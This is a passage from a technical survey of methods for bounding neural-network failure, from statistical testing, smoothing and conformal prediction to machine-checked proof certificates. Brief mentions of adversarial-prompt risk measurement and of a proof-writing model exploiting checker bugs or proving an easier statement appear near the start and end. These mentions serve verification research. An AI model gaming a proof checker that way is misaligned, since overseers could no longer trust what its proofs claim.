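Each sampled prompt has a proven probability bound, but the bound for the whole distribution is statistical, with α = 5%, because the sample may happen to contain unusually many risky prompts. Only a larger sample or a check of every prompt would reduce that error; verifying each prompt more precisely would not. The interval gives only a lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER leaves some prompts undecided and the count treats them as not risky. The result also depends on the chosen distribution, which consists entirely of adversarial prompts, so it does not estimate how often ordinary users see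 a violation.

Wadhwa and colleagues use a similar combination for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They sample 50 chains for each of ten prompts and use BEAVER to compute bounds for the answers that follow each chain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 of the sampled chains contained draft code that the oracle accepted, but BEAVER certified the answer as risky for 80 of these. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure and the answer then included that line, so the result does not show that the model abandoned a secure plan.

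## Statistical bounds from samples

Computing a proven probability bound requires analyzing the network, and the work grows with the number of inputs, states or likely responses. A tester who draws random samples only has to run the system and judge each result, but accepts a chance α of stating a false bound and has to assume the samples resemble what the system will meet in operation.

### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

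Suppose a system fails on a random input with probability p. Then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim, after n passes, that the failure probability is below p, with an error chance of at most α, therefore needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, or n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α)/p

The approximation holds because −ln(1 − p) is very close to p when p is small. For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6.

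| Claimed limit on the failure probability | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 tests | 4,600 tests | 13,800 tests |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 13.8 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra tests. Because α enters through a logarithm, making it ten thousand times smaller only triples the number of tests, whereas a claimed limit a thousand times smaller requires a thousand times as many.

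The rule covers only a series with no failures. After exactly one failure, the same claim of 0.001 at α = 1% needs about 6,600 tests instead of 4,600. The tester also has to fix the plan beforehand. A network with a failure probability of 0.001 passes a series of 4,600 tests by luck 1% of the time, so a tester who keeps drawing new series until one passes, and reports only that one, has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts.

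A valid statistical procedure can produce a false bound, as the example network shows. The requirement y ≤ 1.9 is false, and about 2.6% of inputs drawn uniformly from the square violate it. A hundred uniform samples miss all the violating inputs about 7.5% of the time. A tester working at α = 10% would then claim a failure probability of at most 2.3%, which is below the true value of about 2.6%. The procedure is still valid because it makes this false claim in about 7.5% of repetitions, and α = 10% allows up to 10%.

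Proving part of the property first makes the estimate much more precise for the same number of samples. The cut from the section on solvers, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁, proves that y ≤ 1.9 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.9. Every violation therefore lies in the strip with x₁ above 0.9, which has probability 5%. If the tester draws all 100 samples from that strip, about 51 fail. Multiplying that share by 5% gives an estimate of the failure probability with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points for 100 samples from the whole square.

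### The 10⁻⁹ argument

Engineers have known for decades that this arithmetic rules out some claims. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts from the usual requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. At 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, the average time to a failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, which is 1.14 million years for one copy of the system and 114 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel. A failure-free test series at α = 1% takes 4.6 times as long.

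Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways around the problem, the first of which is a reliability growth model. It extrapolates from the failures that testers find and repair. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

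The other is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail with probability 0.001, and the system fails only when all three do, multiplying gives a system failure probability of 10⁻⁹. This calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at this level. The assumption looks even weaker for networks, since designers often train them on the same data. If one input in a million shows a pedestrian in thick fog and all three networks miss such pedestrians, the system fails with probability at least 10⁻⁶, and a few thousand tests of each network would almost certainly not reveal it.

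Littlewood and Strigini likewise warned in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concluded that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

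Butler and Finelli allow one exception to this argument, a system that testers can run much faster than real time. For example, a system that receives one input per day, but that testers can run ten times per second, needs only 1.3 years of testing. They set this case aside because flight controllers receive ten or more inputs per second. However, a small neural network on modern hardware can process a million inputs per second, and at that speed 4.6 billion tests take 77 minutes.

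A limit of 10⁻⁹ per input is much weaker than a limit of 10⁻⁹ per mission. Ten hours at ten inputs per second contain 360,000 inputs, so the limit per input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which takes 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tests. Running them would take 52 years at a million tests per second, or 19 days on a thousand such machines. For a network this small, the number of tests is no longer the main obstacle. The tester also needs a program that can judge every output and a source of random inputs that matches real operation to within about one part in 10¹⁵, and nobody has such a source. If the tests have to cover the closed loop, simulation time is again an obstacle, because simulating 4.6 billion ten-hour missions a thousand times faster than real time on a thousand machines would take about five years.

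### Randomised smoothing

In one important method, the tester doesn't have to guess the distribution of inputs, because the samples come from noise that the tester adds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier g from any classifier f. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy x + ε, where ε adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to each pixel value.

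Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to its most common class A. If p_A is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every image within distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. Distance is the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where each value lies between 0 and 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255.

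The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to attack. Suppose the attacker moves the image by a vector δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that assign a share p_A of the original cloud to class A, the one that loses the most of that share has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x for the share on the near side to be p_A. If δ is shorter than that, the centre of the cloud stays on the near side, and more than half of the copies still belong to A. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the result holds for any f, however large or irregular. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A alone.

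This theorem contains no chance of error. But p_A is an average over infinitely many noisy copies, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess for A.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how many it assigns to A.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.1%.
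4. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹ of the limit. Otherwise abstain.

With σ = 0.5 and 99,000 copies in class A, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 1.145. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the theorem would give 1.163, so in this case sampling reduces the radius only slightly.

Relying on samples lowers the certified radius more when f is nearly perfect. Even if all 100,000 copies fall in class A, the rule for failure-free tests only bounds the share outside A below ln(1,000)/100,000, or about 0.007%. With σ = 0.5, R therefore cannot exceed 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere. Ten times as many samples raise this maximum only to about 2.2. In experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0.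 More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 1, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 19%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57% to 44%.

The guarantee applies to g, not to f alone, so a developer has to deploy g. But computing g's answer also requires the exact average, which the deployed program can only approximate by drawing more samples. Cohen and colleagues give a separate procedure that returns g's answer or abstains, except with a probability of at most α. A user of a certified prediction therefore relies on two statistical statements, one about the radius and one about the answer. With 100 copies per prediction, the program took 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of the ImageNet images. An attacker can make it abstain much more often by pushing an image towards the edge of the certified region, where the vote is nearly tied.

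In Cohen and colleagues' published results, α matters less than the choice of test images. They tested their method on 500 ImageNet images and reported 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Correcting for certificates that might be wrong, with 99.9% confidence, lowers that figure by about one percentage point, while another random 500 images could easily give a figure four points higher or lower.

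*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) showed that a simple classifier designed to exploit rounding can receive false certificates, because the smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers. More samples do not help, since α accounts only for sampling error.

More recent methods put a denoiser in front of the classifier, usually a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together can be treated as a single f. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. At larger radii, the denoiser may misjudge the noise and give the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to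 handle such images, which raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at radius 1.25.

### Smoothing without random draws

Derandomised smoothing replaces the noise with a finite list of changes, so that a program can try them all and compute the vote exactly.

A simple version works on images with 256 brightness levels. The program rounds every pixel value down to a coarse grid with a spacing of 64 levels, and repeats this for all 64 positions of the grid. The classifier then votes on each of the 64 coarse images. If an attacker changes one value by 3 levels, the rounded value changes for only 3 of the 64 grid positions. If the attacker changes several values, the number of affected positions is at most the total size of the changes in levels. Suppose 60 of the 64 votes are for class A. An attacker has to change 28 votes to force a tie, so the answer cannot change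 if the changes add up to 27 levels or fewer.

The 64 grid positions serve as the noise, and all pixels share the same position, so there are only 64 cases to try. The independent normal noise of Cohen and colleagues has no such short list of cases. The grid-based certificate limits the sum of the changes (the ℓ₁ norm) instead of the ℓ₂ distance.

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) does something similar for graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a set of linked web pages. Its derandomised version deletes all but k of the nodes that can influence a prediction. Many deletions lead to the same prediction, so the program can group them instead of trying each one. The theorem about the vote is of the same kind as in sampled smoothing, but the program counts the votes exactly instead of estimating them. The guarantee therefore needs no confidence level and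 is absolute for the stated set of changes, and the classifier never abstains.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Designers can also obtain an ℓ₂ certificate without any noise, by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

Suppose a positive score f(x) means "pedestrian" and a negative one means "no pedestrian". If f has Lipschitz constant K, the answer cannot change within distance |f(x)|/K of x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this certificate takes one forward pass, compared with 100,000 for smoothing.

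In the example network, the output rises fastest where y = 2x₁, so K = 2. At the origin, y = 0, so the requirement y ≤ 1.9 has a margin of 1.9. The certified radius is 1.9/2 = 0.95, which is exactly the distance to the nearest violation. At (−1, 0), the margin and certified radius are the same as at the origin, but the nearest violation is 1.95 away. The certified radius underestimates this distance because K is a global constant, set by the steepest slope anywhere, even for inputs far from that slope.

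*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Designers therefore multiply the layers' constants, which always gives a valid upper bound. In the example, each of the two layers stretches distances by at most √2, so the product is 2. In deep networks, the product is usually far larger than the exact constant. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.5, the product is about 430,000, and the certified radius is practically zero.

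The usual remedy is to build the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the product. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the matrices orthogonal during training by updating them with small rotations. It approximates each rotation to save time, and once per pass through the data it resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one so that errors do not build up. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its internal values by one position, which also preserves length. LipNeXt reaches 2 billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million, and larger ones soon stopped improving.

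The table compares it with BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and with the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues.

| Images | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | ℓ₂ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing (2019), σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 57.2% | 0.28 |
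| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026), with synthetic training images | 92.7% | 68.6% | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019), σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019), σ = 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026), trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1.0 |

On small images, the best deterministic network now beats the original smoothed classifier. On ImageNet, smoothing from 2019 is still ahead. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is higher than that of LipNeXt, a deterministic network, at the smaller radius of 0.14. Denoisers have improved smoothing since then, so the gap is probably wider than this comparison shows. Larger deterministic networks are narrowing it. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

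Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be wrong, and a lower error rate takes many more samples. The objection to the error rate is weak because the rate can be lowered with little loss. With the same 100,000 samples and σ = 0.5, lowering the permitted error rate α from 0.1% to one in a billion reduces the maximum certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.77, and tripling the samples restores it. Cohen and colleagues also found that their results hardly depended on α. Computation time is a much stronger objection, since certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, which is too slow for a car that must react to each camera image.

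A certificate for one kind of distance may be of little use for another. BRONet is certified for ℓ₂ distance, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.6% to 21.0% when an attack changed every pixel value by up to 8/255. Changing all the values by the full 8/255 moves an image by an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74, well beyond BRONet's certified radii. Interval-trained networks have a certified accuracy of about 35% against this attack.

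### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies statistical sampling to a system that runs over time. A program simulates the closed loop many times, a monitor checks each run against the temporal requirement, and the tester computes a confidence interval from the share of runs that fail.

The drone that always flies fast has a crash probability of exactly 10%, according to the equations in the section on proven bounds. A tester could estimate this to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, from about 6,000 simulated flights. If the tester has no rough estimate beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − α after ln(2/α)/(2ε²) runs, which is about 26,500 here.

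Neither number depends on how many states the drone has or how large its network is, and sampling requires only a simulator. Researchers therefore turn to sampling when a system combines a large network with complicated physics.

The runs have to be independent of each other. Steps within a run are not independent, because a car that drifts out of its lane stays outside it for many steps in a row. A simulated run of one hour therefore counts as one test, however many passes the network makes. Each run also has to end, so sampling alone, like a bounded check, cannot support a claim about unlimited time.

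Every choice in the simulation needs a probability as well. A proof can allow the front car to brake at any rate up to a limit, but a simulator has to draw that rate from some distribution. If it draws uniformly at every step, the front car almost never brakes at full strength for three seconds, so the samples will contain few of the emergency stops that matter most.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held for the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but warns that they may miss rare events. For example, under the rule for failure-free tests, a thousand runs without a crash support an upper limit of about 0.5% on the crash rate at α = 1%, and a crash rate of 0.5% would be far too high for a car.

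### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to the output of any network. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance in metres. The tester collects 999 calibration cases, which played no part in training, and records the size of the network's error in each case as its score. For a miss rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 1.8 metres, the system reports every future prediction with a margin of 1.8 metres on either side.

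To prove this, we add the score of the next case to the 999 calibration scores, which makes 1,000. If all the cases come from the same source in no particular order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the 10 largest, which has probability 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, with n calibration scores and a miss rate ε, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The argument does not depend on the network or on the shape of the distribution.

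The 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets. A particular set of 999 cases may give a threshold that is too low, and in 95% of calibrations the true miss rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Using the 997th smallest score as the threshold instead gives 99.7% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% for the set actually collected.

The 1% is also an average over all kinds of cases, so a correct guarantee may give little protection in a rare kind. If 2% of the driving takes place on ice, the margin could be too small in half of the icy cases and the guarantee would still hold, as long as the margin was large enough in all other cases.

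The same method can bound the outputs of a network. If a tester draws 999 uniform inputs for the two-input example and takes the 990th smallest value of y, the resulting threshold will be close to 1.96. A new random input then has a 99% chance of giving y at or below the threshold, but the true maximum is 2. The calculation needs 999 forward passes, whatever the size of the network.

The developers of NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, used a conformal method alongside their star sets in VNN-COMP 2025. In Kaulen and colleagues' paper, the developers explain that the conformal method scales better to larger networks and inputs but can provide only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's specifications cover every permitted input, but a "holds" verdict from the conformal method is only a statistical bound.

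### Risk bounds

A failure probability doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Two controllers may both leave the lane in 1% of runs, one by five centimetres and the other by two metres. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore give each run a robustness value, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the specification, and then estimate how bad the worst runs are.

Suppose the loss of a run is how far the car leaves its lane, or zero if it stays inside. The value at risk at the 99% level is the loss that only 1% of runs exceed. Sorting sampled runs by loss gives an upper limit on the value at risk, by the same reasoning as in conformal prediction. With 999 runs, the 997th smallest loss is at least the true value at risk with 99.7% confidence.

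The conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst 1% of runs, so unlike the value at risk, it reflects how bad those runs are. But it is harder to bound from samples. Suppose one run in a million has a loss of 10,000. This adds 10,000 × 10⁻⁶/0.01 = 1 to the conditional value at risk, but a sample of 999 runs will almost certainly not include such a run. A valid bound therefore requires a known limit on the largest possible loss, or some other knowledge of how quickly large losses become rare.

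### When the samples stop matching operation

Each method assumes that the samples represent future use in some particular way. The table lists these assumptions and what can break them.

| Method | Assumption | Distribution shift | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free tests | Test inputs are independent draws from the inputs in operation | Snow arrives, but all the tests took place in summer | Submits a known failing input |
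| Randomised smoothing | The noise has the stated distribution and nobody can predict it | Certificates stay valid, though more of the certified answers may be wrong | Changes the image by more than R, or predicts the noise |
| Statistical model checking | The simulator gives random events their true probabilities | Real gusts are stronger than simulated ones | Chooses the other car's actions instead of drawing them at random |
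| Conformal prediction | New cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information | A new camera makes all the errors larger | Picks cases with large errors |
| Risk bounds | Sampled runs are independent and come from the conditions of use | Worn tyres make the car slide further | Steers the system towards its worst runs |

Smoothing depends least on where its inputs come from, because the certifier draws the noise after the image arrives. Its certificate holds for each image separately, even one that an attacker has chosen. However, each attempt has its own chance of error, at most α. If the smoothed classifier is not robust at some radius around an image and α = 0.1%, an attacker who submits that image 1,000 times has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate at that radius.

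For the other methods, the bound weakens as the shift grows. If no event's probability differs by more than d between testing and operation, a failure probability of at most p in testing is at most p + d in operation. If no input is more than L times as likely in operation as in testing, the limit is Lp. In the example network, 2.6% of uniformly distributed inputs violate y ≤ 1.9. If x₁ in operation lies only between 0.5 and 1, every input in that range is four times as likely as before, and the violation rate rises to exactly four times its old value, about 10%.

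The first of these limits is a serious problem for very small probabilities. Suppose that one real input in a million is of a kind that never occurs in the tests. Then d is at least 10⁻⁶. Even if 4.6 billion tests support a bound of 10⁻⁹, the best available bound for operation is about 10⁻⁶, and more tests from the same source do not improve it.

A proof can sometimes cover a distribution shift if a limit on the change is known in advance. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) addresses attacks that move each new input by at most a fixed distance r. If the score has Lipschitz constant 1, the attack can raise it by at most r, so adding r to the conformal threshold restores the stated miss rate. The method ran on ImageNet, where an alternative that relies on a neural-network verifier was too slow to use. Cleaveland and colleagues apply a related idea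 to closed-loop systems. They bound the risk of a changed system by the risk of the original plus an allowance for how far the two systems' runs can diverge.

Without such a limit, a statistical bound gives no protection against an attacker who knows where the network fails, because the attacker can repeatedly submit an input that random sampling would draw only once in a billion times.

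## Proof certificates and small trusted checkers

A proof has no error rate α, but verifiers can have bugs, and they usually return a verdict without a proof. Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running its counterexample through the network, but a "holds" verdict includes no similar evidence. The trusted base of a "holds" verdict, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, therefore includes the whole verifier and its numerical libraries.

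Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, consider most verifiers too complex to prove correct. Their verifier instead outputs a certificate with each "holds" verdict, as solvers for purely logical problems commonly do. A separate checker program goes through the certificate step by step. A bug in the verifier can then waste time or produce a certificate that fails the check, but it can't lead anyone to accept a false "holds" as long as the checker is correct.

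### Farkas multipliers and the proof tree

Suppose a solver reports that no numbers x and y satisfy both x − y ≥ 1 and y − x ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities confirms it, because the variables cancel and leave 0 ≥ 1. In longer lists of constraints, the variables may cancel only after multiplying some inequalities by positive numbers, known as Farkas multipliers. For constraints aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ, they are numbers wᵢ ≥ 0 with

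Σ wᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σ wᵢbᵢ > 0

A solver can prove that a finite list of linear constraints aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ has no solution by giving nonnegative multipliers wᵢ for which Σ wᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σ wᵢbᵢ > 0. The weighted sum of the constraints is then 0 ≥ Σ wᵢbᵢ, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. A solver may need thousands of steps to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

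ReLUs are not linear, so a certificate for a network also has to record how the solver split the problem into cases. It does this with a proof tree. Each branching point has one branch where a particular ReLU is on and one where it is off, and each leaf has its own multipliers. For the example network and the specification y ≤ 2.5, the solver looks for an input with y ≥ 2.5, and the tree has three leaves:

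| Leaf | Output | Weighted inequalities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ off | y = h₂ | 1 × (y − 2.5 ≥ 0), 1 × (2 − h₂ ≥ 0) | −0.5 ≥ 0 |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (y − 2.5 ≥ 0), 1 × (1 − x₁ ≥ 0), 1 × (1 − x₂ ≥ 0) | −0.5 ≥ 0 |
| Both on | y = 2x₁ | 1 × (y − 2.5 ≥ 0), 2 × (1 − x₁ ≥ 0) | −0.5 ≥ 0 |

The leaf with h₁ off uses the bound h₂ ≤ 2, which is not one of the original constraints, so the certificate includes a lemma that proves it. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1, we have z₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2.

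The checker has four tasks:

1. Confirm that the starting constraints describe the right network and specification.
2. Confirm that each branching point covers both states of its ReLU.
3. Check the derivation of each lemma.
4. Multiply and add the inequalities at each leaf, and confirm that the result is a contradiction.

None of this involves searching, and it doesn't matter how the solver found the multipliers or why it split on h₁ first. But the checker must visit every leaf, and a hard query can have millions.

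### Verifiers that produce proofs

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) developed the first method for producing such certificates, and built it into Marabou. Marabou stores its constraints as equations, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, so its certificates need multipliers only for the equations. In the leaf with both units on, the equations combine into

2x₁ + a₁ + a₂ − y = 0

where a = h − z is 0 for any unit that is on. The checker looks up the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5, finds that the left side is at most −0.5, and concludes that it cannot equal 0.

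Desmartin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs and formally verified it in the proof system Imandra. In *PICID*, Isac and colleagues describe it as the only formally verified checker for neural network proofs that they know of. The checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

Proofs can also be inconveniently large. A verifier records every lemma it derives during its search, although many turn out to be useless. The proof minimisation method of Isac and colleagues works backwards from each leaf. It uses the multipliers to identify the limits the leaf uses, and keeps only the lemmas needed to derive those limits, directly or indirectly. It then looks for lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. For example, if the solver had already established that h₂ ≤ 2.3, the first leaf in the table would still end in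 a contradiction, −0.2 ≥ 0, without the lemma h₂ ≤ 2, so that lemma could be removed. On average, depending on the benchmark, the best version of the method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but the verifier took 7–20% longer.

PICID, which combines Marabou with the logical solver CaDiCaL, uses the same backward analysis to learn clauses that speed up its search. In the example, the leaf with h₁ off gives the clause "h₁ is on". The other two leaves give "h₁ is off or h₂ is on" and "h₁ is off or h₂ is off". Together, these two clauses imply that h₁ is off, which contradicts the first clause. Each clause comes with its own proof. On average, PICID reached its "holds" verdicts 2.3 to 5 times faster than a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format.

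PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, so it did not need a new checker. Carcara, an independent program, checks the proofs using exact arithmetic and has far less code than PICID. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but other tools can translate Alethe proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle for a stricter check.

The table shows the results for the version of PICID that works on several cases in parallel.

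| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Queries | "Holds" verdicts | Proofs that passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 110 | 98 |
| Cersyve | 64–198 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| safeNLP | 128 | 1,080 | 263 | 216 |
| MNIST digits | 512–1,024 | 540 | 215 | 207 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs were valid, but that figure excludes verdicts without a finished check. Carcara confirmed the entire proof for 527 of the 598 "holds" verdicts, or 88%. PICID settled another 54 during preprocessing, which produces no proof, and 12 checks ran out of time or memory.

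The remaining five verdicts are the best argument for certificates, because without certificates they would have looked just like the other 593. Carcara rejected two of the proofs as invalid. The other three contained holes, which are steps that PICID marks as unproved when its own test of the multipliers fails. One of these three came from a Cersyve query on which PICID wrongly returned "holds" for a specification that Marabou had found to be false.

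### The cost in scale

The larger of the two MNIST networks has about 400,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN, which produces no such proofs, settled every competition query about a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. α,β-CROWN is also much faster. It often needs about two seconds for an ACAS Xu query, while PICID settled 155 of the 180 with up to 90 minutes for each. General-purpose SMT solvers that produce proofs are slower still. One of them, cvc5, did not settle any ACAS Xu query within two hours.

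The fast verifiers rely on bound propagation, which is harder to turn into a detailed certificate. In the example, the bound y ≤ 3 follows from adding h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1, h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1 and x₁ ≤ 1, so its certificate consists of three multipliers, each equal to 1. But the first two inequalities hold only because each z lies between −2 and 2. In a deep network, such limits depend on all earlier layers, and a full certificate has to derive them for every unstable unit. PICID does not use bound propagation, and its developers say this is why it does not scale as well as the best verifiers.

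NeuralSAT (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) does use these methods and writes shorter, less detailed proofs. Its checker has to fill in the missing steps by repeatedly calling a mixed-integer solver, so the trusted base includes that solver, which works with rounded numbers. In Isac and colleagues' comparison, NeuralSAT settled all 180 ACAS Xu queries, but only 58 of its 135 "holds" verdicts had a checked proof. On the queries that every tool solved, NeuralSAT took an average of 49 seconds to reach a "holds" verdict and 731 seconds to check the proof. Single-threaded PICID took 226 and 114 seconds, so it was slower to reach a verdict but faster to reach a checked proof.

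Another approach is to prove a verifier's rules sound once, instead of producing a certificate for every query. Researchers have done this for verifiers that use over-approximation, with the rules written in a special-purpose language. The guarantee assumes that the verifier implements those rules correctly. Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger (2026) went further and verified an entire network verifier in the proof assistant Rocq, but it handles networks of only a few neurons.

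VNN-COMP's organisers name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal, but requiring them now would exclude most of the competition's impressive results.

### Language models as proof writers

The multipliers can come from anywhere, even a lucky guess, because the checker ignores their source. Lean already works this way on a small scale. Its command `linarith` uses code that nobody needs to trust to search for Farkas multipliers, then builds a proof from them for Lean's kernel to check. The kernel is a small program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows a fixed list of logical rules. Everything outside the kernel, including any AI system that writes proofs, can at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

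Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects a made-up proof and the model only has to try again. Chance affects how long the work takes but not whether the result is true. If a model writes a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding within about 300 attempts, and that proof is as valid as one found on the first attempt. In statistical testing, by contrast, a tester who draws new samples until a series passes will eventually "confirm" a false claim.

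Repeated attempts are still risky if the checker has a bug, because a model that tries often enough may stumble on it. A presentation from the developers of Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels, in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

A proof can also mislead when the kernel has no bugs, for example by adding a convenient axiom or proving an easier statement under the same name. Anthropic had to rule this out in 2026, when its model Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to read. Lean accepted it and confirmed that it uses only the three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the statement matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says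 Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, inspected the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs and found that they only defined a convenience command.

### Proofs about compiled software

Everyday software is a better comparison with safety-critical systems than pure mathematics is. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Each test already contains a specification, namely that the program should not crash, so Claude's task was to prove that this holds for all inputs, not just the ones tested.

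EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Testing could not establish this, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

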